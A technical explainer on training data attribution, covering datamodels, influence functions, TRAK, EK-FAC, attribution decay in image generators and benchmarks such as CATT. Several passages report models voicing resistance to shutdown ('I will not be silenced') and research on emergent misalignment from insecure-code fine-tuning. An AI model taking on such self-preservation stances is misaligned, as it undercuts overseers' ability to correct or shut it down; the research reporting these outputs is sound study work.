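The 0.4 is the average effect of adding document 1 to a random selection of the other documents, and in this example it equals document 1's Shapley value.

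The fitted effect of a document also depends on the size of the random subsets. If each document has probability $p$ of being included, the fitted effect of document 1 is $0.8(1-p)$, which is 0.72 when subsets contain a tenth of the data, 0.4 when they contain half and 0.08 when they contain nine tenths. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same problem for a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If nearly every subset contains many similar planes, the fitted effect of each one is close to zero, even when their total effect is large. For one test photograph, datamodels fitted on subsets containing a tenth of CIFAR-10 identified a set of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted on subsets containing half of it had missed.

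As more documents state the same fact, the sum of their individual effects underestimates their joint effect more severely. If ten documents each state the fact and each subset contains half the data, each document gets an effect of about 0.0016. The ten effects add up to 0.016, but removing all ten documents would lower the probability by 0.8. Adding scores can also overestimate the joint effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates may each look highly influential on their own, so adding their scores counts the same contribution twice.

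As with prompts, adding interaction terms solves the problem. The probability in the three-document example is exactly $0.1 + 0.8(z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2)$. Butler and colleagues applied their search for interactions to CIFAR-10 and found redundant groups of very similar images, as well as groups of images from different classes that the classifier needed together.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, measured how much it helps for a datamodel to represent interactions among groups of training examples. They built an arithmetic task in which a model must carry out several steps in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several interchangeable groups of training examples taught the same step. With 24 groups and 1,024 training subsets, a linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.669, where 0 is perfect, while a datamodel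 that could represent interactions among many groups had an error of 0.071.

That task was designed to contain strong interactions, and the gain was smaller on more ordinary data. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the share of variation explained rose from 58% to 67%. Linear datamodels also predicted targeted removals well on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images picked for their apparent relevance to a photograph, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. Additive credit can therefore be a good approximation, but a user has to test it on removals of whole groups to know whether it is.

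### When two runs on the same data differ

The three-document example gives each subset a fixed result. Real training varies from run to run, because it starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation for a language model with 300 million parameters. Over five runs on the same data, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. It was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied and 0.0072 when only the order of the data did, so either source alone can cause most of the variation.

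Differences of this size can easily hide the effect of a single document. If removing a document raised this loss by 0.001, an experimenter would need about 540 runs with the document and 540 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models to measure the effects of removing just 50 examples, one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and one without each example.

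Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that this noise is often larger than the influence of a single example. They recommend trusting an attribution only when the example affects the prediction consistently across runs, which they found was rare.

Methods that estimate influence from a single run have the same weakness. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, swapping the places of two images of the same digit in the training order. One of the images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

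The usual remedy is to average over runs, as in the definition of influence given earlier, but an average leaves out information that may matter. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by one point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. A developer who plans to train once should remove the first, while one who plans to train many times and keep the best model gains more by removing the second.

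Panda and colleagues therefore define influence as a statistical test of how easily someone could tell the results of many training runs with the example from the results of many runs without it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, also compare whole distributions of results. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method based on averages would have ranked it below another example that shifted the average more.

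All these definitions describe what a training procedure tends to produce. Someone with a complaint about a released model usually wants to know about that particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) calls measuring influence on one particular model single-model attribution. Suppose 60% of runs with a document produce a model that answers "Italy", compared with 50% of runs without it. The document's average influence is then 10 percentage points, but we can't tell from that whether a particular model that answers "Italy" would have done so without the document.

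To find out how a change in the data would have affected a particular run, the experimenter has to repeat that run with the same initial parameters and the same order of data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that only a change in the data can then change the output. A method that could predict the result of every such repeat would also give the average influence across runs, but knowing the average isn't enough to predict what would have happened in a single run.

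Even when researchers repeat a training run exactly except for one removed example, they must choose what, if anything, replaces it. *LoRIF* deleted the example from its batch of eight and trained on the other seven, which kept later batches the same. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) replaced it with a black image.

### Attribution decay

Zheng Dai and David Gifford, of MIT, also found a way to remove an image's influence completely without retraining, if the image generator is designed for it from the start. Their generator is an ensemble of diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to make a picture. Most of the ensembles in their 2024 paper have 22 components, each trained on about half of the data. The generator averages the components' outputs at each step. To remove an image's influence, Dai and Gifford switch off every component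 that trained on it, then generate the picture again from the same starting noise.

This works only if removing one source doesn't also remove another. For example, an ensemble with four components can handle six artists if each artist's work is used to train a different pair of components. If artist A's work was used to train components 1 and 2, switching those off removes A's influence completely. Every other artist's work was used to train at least one of components 3 and 4, so it still has an influence. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components, and with 22 there are 705,432 ways to choose 11.

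The removal is exact in the sense that no trace of the source remains. It isn't the same as retraining the whole ensemble without that source, because half of the components are missing, and their absence may itself change the result.

Dai and Gifford therefore compared the method with retraining. Using sets of 384 small images, they trained 385 single models, one on the full set and one without each image. For each generated picture, they found the eight training images whose removal changed it most and checked whether these included any of the eight that looked most like it. This happened for 283 of 1,024 pictures with retraining and 272 with the ensemble, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods gave similar overall results, but this doesn't show that they pick out the same images.

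Their larger study appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. They also trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data, and the ensembles' pictures were about as good by standard measures. The ensembles did poorly with little data but improved faster as the amount grew.

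For each generated picture $y$, they made every alternative version $y_{\setminus i}$ that lacks one source, and measured the distance to the most different one:

$$r(y) = \max_i\, d(y,\, y_{\setminus i}).$$

They call this the counterfactual radius, the most that any single source could have mattered. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. They call this shrinkage attribution decay. With enough data, removing any one image, all of one artist's work or every photograph of one person often left the generated picture unchanged. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes one picture from the study alongside 744 alternatives, each made without a different one of the 744 artists in the training data.

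"Stayed the same" usually means that the change was too small to notice. In the 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford looked for outputs that didn't change at all by generating digits in which every pixel was either black or white. Only 14 of 3,731 digits stayed identical whichever source they removed.

The conventional models in the 2026 comparison show that the ensembles are competent generators. The evidence that removal affects both kinds of model in the same way comes instead from a separate check, in which Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 models at small scale and found the same decay. They also tested whether the radius shrinks only because one source is a smaller share of a larger dataset, but the decay persisted when they kept the removed share constant.

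Because of attribution decay, an output's resemblance to a training image is weak evidence that the image influenced it. In the 2024 paper, a generator trained on 8,192 handwritten digits produced some digits that each closely matched a training image, yet removing the matching image from the training data did not visibly change them.

### Redundant causes, credit and copying

Dai draws a stronger conclusion, telling MIT that a piece of data didn't affect the output if removing it doesn't change the output. If this holds for every piece, Dai said, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

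The three-document example is a counterexample to Dai's argument. Removing document 1 or document 2 alone changes nothing, so by Dai's reasoning neither affected the answer. But removing both lowers the probability of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.1. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two fires reach a house together and either would have destroyed it, removing one fire alone wouldn't have saved the house, but few people would conclude that fire didn't cause the damage. Dai and Gifford acknowledge in their 2024 paper that they don't consider removing several sources in combination.

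A small radius could also mean that influence is spread thinly over many sources, rather than that the sources are redundant. A picture of a face might depend slightly on each of 100,000 photographs, with no small group able to produce it. It would then be reasonable to say that no individual photographer deserves much credit. Removing one source at a time can't distinguish this from a case where any one of ten near-identical photographs is enough, but removing groups chosen for their similarity to the picture could. If the photographs are redundant, the picture should change sharply once the last of the ten is removed, whereas if influence is spread thinly, it should change gradually as the removed group grows.

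In the CIFAR-10 experiments, removing 250 or fewer chosen images was enough to change the classifier's answer for half of the test photographs, so small groups can matter a great deal in a large dataset. Those models classify images, so the comparison with models that generate them is only suggestive. Removing a constant share of the data, as Dai and Gifford did, doesn't rule out redundancy either, unless that share includes all the near-duplicates.

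Their ensembles are also badly suited to this test. Each source is in about half of the components, so removing two unrelated sources leaves about a quarter of the components, and removing six would usually leave none. The researchers can remove a large group only if they choose it before training and assign all of it to the same components, as they did with each artist's work.

For credit, the result mainly rules out paying each artist according to what would change without that artist's work. Such a scheme would pay almost nobody, even if the generator would be useless without any artists' work. A scheme based on Shapley values, like the one described earlier for publishers, would still divide the full amount. In the three-document example, each document about the cheese would get 0.4, and with ten such documents each would get 0.08. These payments follow from a rule for sharing credit,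 and no measurement can show that the rule is fair.

An output with a small radius can still be a copy. Suppose that 100 websites host the same photograph, a developer collects all 100 copies as separate sources, and the generator reproduces the photograph exactly. Removing any one copy would not change the output, so the output is unattributable by the radius test even though it is plainly a copy. The 2024 paper suggests that unattributable pictures might fall outside existing copyright standards, because the generator could have made them without access to any given work. In this example, however, the generator had access to all 100 copies of the photograph.

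Yavuz raises a harder case with David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai says that if a developer removed all of Hockney's work from the training data, a generator might still produce something like the painting from parodies and other traces of it. Someone could then argue in court that the painting played no part. But the parodies exist because of the painting, so Hockney's work would still influence the output after his files were removed.

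An artist can object that a company trained on a work without permission, whatever the generator later produces. Dai told Yavuz it was "sort of ironic" that, if training on people's data is infringement, training on more of it makes the output less infringing.

Applying the study's results to commercial systems also requires a large extrapolation. The largest training set in the study had about 160,000 images, while Yavuz puts the number for commercial generators in the billions. MIT says it is an open question whether large language models show the same decay.

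James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution will probably fail for the models people care about, and that courts will need other ways to assess copying. Gifford instead wants companies to adopt the new design so that they can show their outputs don't derive from individual people or works. To show this convincingly, a company would have to find all the copies and close imitations of a work before training and assign them to the same components, so that it could switch them all off at once.

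## Estimating a document's influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate a document's effect without retraining, using gradients from the finished model. They estimate how the model would change if the document counted slightly more or less during training, then scale that estimate up to the effect of removing the document entirely. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to find data points that distort an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

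### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the total loss, $L(\theta) = \sum_j \ell_j(\theta)$, where $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$. At the minimum, the gradient of $L$ is zero. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from this condition, and the argument has three steps:

1. Count training example $i$ slightly more, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
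2. Work out how far the best parameters move. The extra term pulls on them with gradient $\varepsilon \nabla \ell_i$. If they move by $\delta$, the gradient of $L$ changes from zero to about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the curvature of $L$. They settle where the two gradients cancel, so $\delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$.
3. Work out how the loss on the query changes. Multiply each parameter's movement by the query's gradient for that parameter, and add up the results.

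Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon = -1$, so the predicted change in the query's loss is

$$\Delta \ell_q \approx \nabla \ell_q(\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

- $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It measures how hard the example was pulling on each parameter.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. For each pair of parameters, it gives the effect of changing one on the gradient for the other. Its inverse turns a pull into a distance, since the same pull moves the parameters further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.
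- $\nabla \ell_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the query, such as the question about caciocavallo with the answer "Italy".

A positive result means that the loss would rise without the example, so the example was helping the model give that answer.

### Removing 9 from 1, 2 and 9

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the training data is 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$. The total loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean of the data, which is 4.

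At $\theta = 4$, the gradient for the example 9 is $4 - 9 = -5$. Each example contributes a curvature of 1, so $H = 3$. The formula predicts that removing 9 will shift the estimate by $-5/3$, or $-1.67$. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is $-2.5$.

The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, which is 3. Removing the example 9 reduces the curvature to 2, and dividing $-5$ by 2 gives the correct answer. The formula is nearly right for a small change in how much 9 counts. If 9 counts for 10% less, the estimate moves by $-0.172$, and the formula predicts $-0.167$.

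With $n$ numbers, removing one shifts the mean by $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted amount, so the error is negligible in a dataset of a million. But the error is still significant when removing a large group. Removing half of the numbers shifts the mean by twice the sum of their individual predictions.

The third step of the derivation adds another error because it treats the query's loss as a linear function of $\theta$. Suppose the query is a new number, 1. Its loss at $\theta = 4$ is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the formula predicts a change of $3 \times (-1.67) = -5$. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss after removing 9 is 0.125.

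### Why the Hessian is the obstacle

The Hessian of a network with $d$ parameters has $d^2$ entries. That is a trillion entries for a million parameters, and about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ for 52 billion. A matrix that large is far too big to store, let alone invert.

The Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse. If a network multiplies two parameters together, doubling one and halving the other leaves its output unchanged. The loss is flat in that direction, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small amount of curvature in every direction. Kreer and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their trained values.

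Damping changes what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, notes that in neural networks these functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this is the result of adjusting the finished model to fit the example less well, while penalising changes to its other predictions and to its parameters. Training from scratch without the example could lead to a different model, so an accurate estimate of the adjustment's effect can still be wrong about the effect of retraining.

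EK-FAC, TRAK and Bayesian influence functions deal with the Hessian in different ways. EK-FAC approximates it one layer at a time and ignores curvature that links different layers. Within each layer, it assumes that the curvature splits into two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million parameters, so its part of the full Hessian would have 256 trillion entries, while the two matrices have 16 million each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated amount of curvature in each direction. Kreer and colleagues point out that some error remains however much data one uses, because real curvature doesn't split exactly into two such matrices.

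TRAK, the method Park and colleagues introduced along with the linear datamodeling score, shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each one by a random matrix that compresses millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how well any two gradients align. The score of document $d$ for query $q$ is

$$\tau(d, q) = (1 - \bar p_d)\; \phi_q^\top \left(\Phi^\top \Phi + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \phi_d.$$

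Here $\phi$ is a compressed gradient of the log-odds, $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training documents, $\lambda$ is the damping, and $\bar p_d$ is the average probability the model gives to the document's tokens. The matrix in brackets replaces the Hessian and has only a few thousand rows. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which applies the method to image generators, notes that the compressed gradients can be stored and reused for later queries.

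Bayesian influence functions don't use the Hessian at all. Kreer and colleagues start from the trained parameters and let them wander at random, with a penalty that keeps them close to where they began. At each step, they record the loss on every training example and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example supports the answer. The predicted effect of removal is the covariance

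$$\Delta \ell_q \approx \operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),\, \ell_q(\theta)\big).$$

For the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the covariance between the loss on 9 and the estimate is also $-1.67$, so the method agrees exactly with the classical formula in this case.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, Bayesian influence functions predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, but took about five times as long. On the largest language models in the comparison, they were about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a job with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Kreer and colleagues couldn't check accuracy on those models because retraining them would have taken too much computing. On a language model with 14 million parameters, which they could retrain, their method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling parameters properly. The method also takes about 2,000 random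 steps, each of which requires running the model on every document under study. In slides for a 2026 conference, Kreer and colleagues give the method's current limits as about 50 million tokens of text and models of about 3 billion parameters.

### The 2023 study of models up to 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Roger Grosse and others at Anthropic used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. According to their paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the largest model to which influence functions had previously been applied was an image-processing model with 300 million parameters.

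Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that larger models seemed to draw on training text in a more abstract way. In one query, a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they were about survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions. The researchers also translated the query into Korean and Turkish, and the influence of the same ten English sequences on the translated queries grew considerably with model size.

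A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical answer, but no single sequence had enough influence to suggest that the model was reciting it. For some queries, influence was concentrated in the first and last layers, which dealt with exact wording, and for others it was concentrated in the middle layers, which dealt with themes.

These findings are estimates. The researchers checked EK-FAC's approximations against the proximal Bregman response function, but they didn't remove the sequences and retrain a 52-billion-parameter model. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on text used to pre-train language models, warns that a high score may come from a feature that often occurs alongside the one of interest. A sequence about a robot begging for its life might score highly because of its theme or because it is first-person dialogue.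 To tell which, a researcher would need test documents that have one feature but not the other.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. The paper gives three causes. First, estimating the inverse Hessian of such a large model introduces unavoidable errors. Second, fine-tuning may stop before the model reaches a minimum, which the derivation assumes it has reached. Third, a change in the parameters doesn't necessarily change what the model does. Better approximations could reduce the first problem, and longer training could reduce the second. The third would remain even with an exact calculation, because a large change in the loss can leave the model's answer the same.

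*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing training examples or giving them more weight.

The benchmark *DATE-LM* compares attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing useful training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler methods, such as having a language model judge each example directly, sometimes did as well or better. In the toxicity test, methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Attribution methods did much worse when the harmless set included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples but train the model to do the opposite. A developer who filtered data this way might remove examples that make the model safer.

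### CATT and the effect of repeated facts

Benchmarks like this differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a method fails. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which changes one property of the training data at a time.

In the paper's main test, the language model Qwen3.5-4B learned 50 invented functions, each with one invented symbol that it always returns. The names and symbols were new tokens, so the model could learn the correct answers only from the fine-tuning documents. Another language model wrote these documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. The query, "The output of f7(67) is", used a phrase that appeared in none of the documents.

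If $N$ documents describe a function, a method's recall is the share of them that it places in its top $N$. Random ranking would score 0.02. The table gives recall for four gradient methods and for BM25, a keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Grad-Dot is the influence formula without the Hessian, so it measures how well the two gradients align. The last column gives recall with distractors added, which are one-line documents that copy the query's wording and end in the right symbol but describe a different function.

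| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact | 50, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. Much of that fall came from compressing the gradients too far, since a version that compressed them less still found half of the documents. Yu and colleagues kept total training constant, so the model went through each document 200 times when there was one per fact and 4 times when there were 50. The fall may therefore reflect less training on each document as well as the same fact appearing in more documents.

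BM25 found nearly all of each function's documents because the function's name appears only in them. But BM25 never uses the model, so it would give the same ranking even if the model had learned nothing from those documents.

In a second test, the researchers taught the model arbitrary rules, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the "Birch" queue and all other luggage to "Cedar". No gradient method scored above 0.32, while BM25 scored 1.00.

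### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way the methods score individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the standard loss nearly erases their gradients. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(\text{standard loss}) = (1 - p)\,\nabla(\text{negative log-odds}).$$

Suppose a document says that caciocavallo comes from Italy. After training, the model may give "Italy" a probability of 0.99, which multiplies that word's gradient by 0.01. An irrelevant, unpredictable word elsewhere in the document, with a probability of 0.1, has its gradient multiplied by 0.9. Other things being equal, the irrelevant word counts 90 times as much as "Italy". This imbalance grows as the model learns the fact better.

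The first fix takes gradients of the negative log-odds, which removes the factor $1 - p$. The second averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so hundreds of irrelevant tokens don't dilute the score. This also removes an advantage the distractors had from being about twenty times shorter than the real documents.

With 50 documents per fact and distractors, Grad-Dot's recall on one model was 0.01 originally, 0.30 with top tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds gradients alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all the tests, the two repairs together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. They didn't fix the standard version of TRAK, which compresses a whole document's gradient at once and so has no scores for single tokens. With log-odds gradients alone, its recall at 50 documents per fact was still 0.07.

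Grad-Dot's success suggests that the Hessian wasn't the main problem in the function test. The Hessian mattered more for the routing rules, where the repaired EK-FAC reached an average recall of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the repaired Grad-Dot.

CATT's models are unusual, however, because fine-tuning them on invented facts damaged their general knowledge. Accuracy on a broad exam fell from 49.5% to between 20% and 34% in the three models the researchers tested. The researchers therefore also tried the repairs on FTRACE-TREX, a set of about 1.6 million training examples made from encyclopedia sentences. They chose 50 facts that a model with 300 million parameters had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model with eight random seeds. Retraining on the full data gave an average accuracy of 86% on these facts.

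| Method used to choose the examples | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the examples stating each fact that it removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds gradients | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds gradients | 44 | 27% |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds gradients | 22 | 17% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 9 | 100% |

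The log-odds gradients improved every method, while scoring only the top tokens made little further difference. In the last row, removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so accuracy depended mostly on other text. Some of the highest-ranked examples taught a general pattern of answers. For instance, a model might answer that a cheese is Italian based on documents about similar cheeses. Removing EK-FAC's selection also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 15 points.

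These results make BM25's near-perfect scores on CATT less impressive. BM25 is very good at finding documents that state a fact, but on FTRACE-TREX those were mostly not the documents that gave the model its answer. The results also count against a general claim that influence functions fail on language models, since removing the right 0.7% of the training examples cut accuracy on the chosen facts by about half.

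### Attributing a concept instead of one answer

A single answer is a poor query for finding out why a model has become, say, malicious, because the model could express malice in many ways and any one answer also contains words unrelated to it. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that recommended a weapon to a user who wanted revenge, and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. When they grouped the most influential training data by topic, ordinary influence functions turned up legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while their own method turned up criminality, conspiracy theories and slavery.

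Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of a concept. Researchers first find a direction $v$ in the model's activations that corresponds to the concept, for example by comparing activations on malicious and harmless answers. The strength of the concept on input $x$ is the dot product of $v$ with the activations $a(x)$, and the influence formula becomes

$$I_v = \nabla_\theta \big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i.$$

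Concept Influence still requires the Hessian. If we treat the Hessian as the identity matrix and simplify further, the formula reduces to comparing the activations on a training example with $v$. The simplest version, Vector Filter, is the dot product $v^\top a(x_i)$. Vector Filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian.

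Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. They ranked the examples in four datasets, half of which were bad examples, then removed some and retrained the model. A language model graded how "evil" the new model's answers were. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on just the highest-ranked examples raised it roughly tenfold.

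Vector Filter worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being measured, as with malicious opinions. It sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were wrong answers to maths problems. The method measures only how much an example resembles the "evil" direction before training, and wrong answers resemble it little, even if training on many of them makes the model worse. Vector Filter therefore relies on a guess about what bad data looks like, though the guess is often good.

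This guess was very useful on ordinary data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public collection of human-written conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

The methods often scored individual examples differently. Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, and a weaker correlation on the fourth. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could exploit such differences by choosing whichever method supports their claim about the data. A company that wanted to deny using an author's work could try several methods and publish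 only the one that gave the work a low score.

### STRIDE

STRIDE, by Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoids gradients of the large model and goes back to the idea behind datamodels. Instead of training a separate model on each subset of the data, it keeps one finished model fixed and trains a small add-on for each subset, which shifts the model's predictions as extra training on that subset might. For subset $k$, the adjusted scores for the next token are

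$$\tilde o_k(x) = o(x) + B(h_x)\,a_k,$$

where $o(x)$ are the original scores, $h_x$ are the model's activations, $B$ is a small network that all the add-ons share, and $a_k$ is specific to the subset. To explain an answer, the researchers apply each add-on, record how much the loss changes, and use Lasso to find a few training examples that account for the changes. As with ContextCite, this works with few measurements if few examples matter. In the largest case, they used 1,000 subsets to score 11.4 million examples.

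The researchers trained language models of up to 1.38 billion parameters and compared each method's predictions with the results of retraining. On the largest model, STRIDE had a linear datamodeling score of 0.167. LoGra, a gradient method that compresses gradients layer by layer, scored 0.114, and comparing the meaning of the texts scored 0.128. STRIDE took about 10 hours, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGra. When the models were fine-tuned on instructions, STRIDE beat all the other methods on two of four datasets, while AirRep, a text encoder trained to predict influence, did better on the other two.

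STRIDE scored highest in that comparison, but far below ContextCite's scores for parts of a prompt. A score this low gives little reason to trust any single attribution. In one example, the language model OLMo-2-7B continued a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "I will not be silenced". STRIDE traced this to advice for government contractors about a federal government shutdown. The model may have mixed up the two meanings, or STRIDE may have picked the document only because it shares a word with the prompt.

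In another experiment, the researchers tested whether each method measures a text's effect on the model or only matches text. They leaked maths test questions into a model's training data, then checked how many of the copies each method could find. LoGra found 62% of them, and LoGra combined with STRIDE found 74%. AirRep found more, but it found a slightly higher share of the questions the model had not memorised (94%) than of those it had (90%). It was recognising identical text, which proves that a question was in the training data but not that the model learned from it.

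### Training on the answer and checking the documents

The influence formula gives the same number if the query and the training example swap places, because the Hessian is symmetric. Researchers can therefore train the finished model a little on its own answer and check which documents are affected. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. They make two copies of the model and take ten training steps with each, one towards the answer, making it more likely, and one away from it. The score of training example $x$ is the difference in its loss between the two copies,

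$$I(x) = \big|\ell(x, \theta_{\text{towards}}) - \ell(x, \theta_{\text{away}})\big|.$$

This method needs no gradients for the training examples. But each new answer requires making two more copies of the model and running both over all the training data, so the computation grows with the number of answers to explain.

Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on novels. They took the top-ranked examples, trained the original model on them for one more step, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. The method's top ten examples changed the probability by 78% on Wikipedia, compared with 57% for BM25, 9% for a gradient method called TrackStar, and 9% for random examples. BM25 did best when they used only the top example, probably because generated facts often repeat the wording of one source. On the novels,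 a method that compares the meaning of texts did best in three of the four tests with the fewest examples, and the two-way method did best in all three tests with the most.

Training in both directions was better than training in one. With the top three Wikipedia examples, the change was 101% using both copies, 83% using only the copy trained away from the answer, and 23% using only the copy trained towards it.

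Because the score uses an absolute value, it can't distinguish a document that supports an answer from one that opposes it. A text saying that caciocavallo comes from Canada could rank as highly as one saying that it comes from Italy. The main test has the same limitation, since it counts any change in probability as a success. However, the researchers did run the removal test on the small model trained on novels. For each of four generated passages, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retrained the model. The loss on the passages rose more after removing the examples chosen by their method than after removing those chosen by the three rival methods, so at least some of the examples their method found had been supporting the output.

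## Finding influential documents with search, language-model judges and small models

Most gradient methods must run the target model on every document they score, and the training data of a large language model can contain trillions of tokens. Researchers have three options that need less computation. They can search the data for text similar to the model's answer, which works only if influential text resembles the output. They can prompt another language model to pick out the documents that would produce the behaviour, which works only if a reader could recognise those documents from their content. Or they can calculate influence on a much smaller model and assume that the same documents influence the large one.

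### Searching for matching text

The simplest search looks for exact word matches. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace finds passages in that data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Because the list is sorted, each look-up halves the remaining range, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

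As with the leaked maths questions, a match proves that the words were in the training data but not that the model learned from them. Suppose a model writes "caciocavallo comes from southern Italy", and one travel blog contains that exact sentence. The model may have learned the fact from fifty other pages that word it differently, in which case removing the blog would change nothing. The absence of a match doesn't rule out a source either, because the model could have learned the fact from a paraphrase or from a page in Italian.

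Embedding search can find paraphrases. A text encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the answer $q$ and each document $d$ into lists of numbers, $e_q$ and $e_d$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then ranks documents by cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_d}{\lVert e_q \rVert\, \lVert e_d \rVert}.$$

Embedding search could find "Caciocavallo is made in Calabria", which shares only one word with the model's answer. But it might also rank a page of caciocavallo recipes highly, even if the page never mentions where the cheese comes from. Like BM25, embedding search never uses the target.

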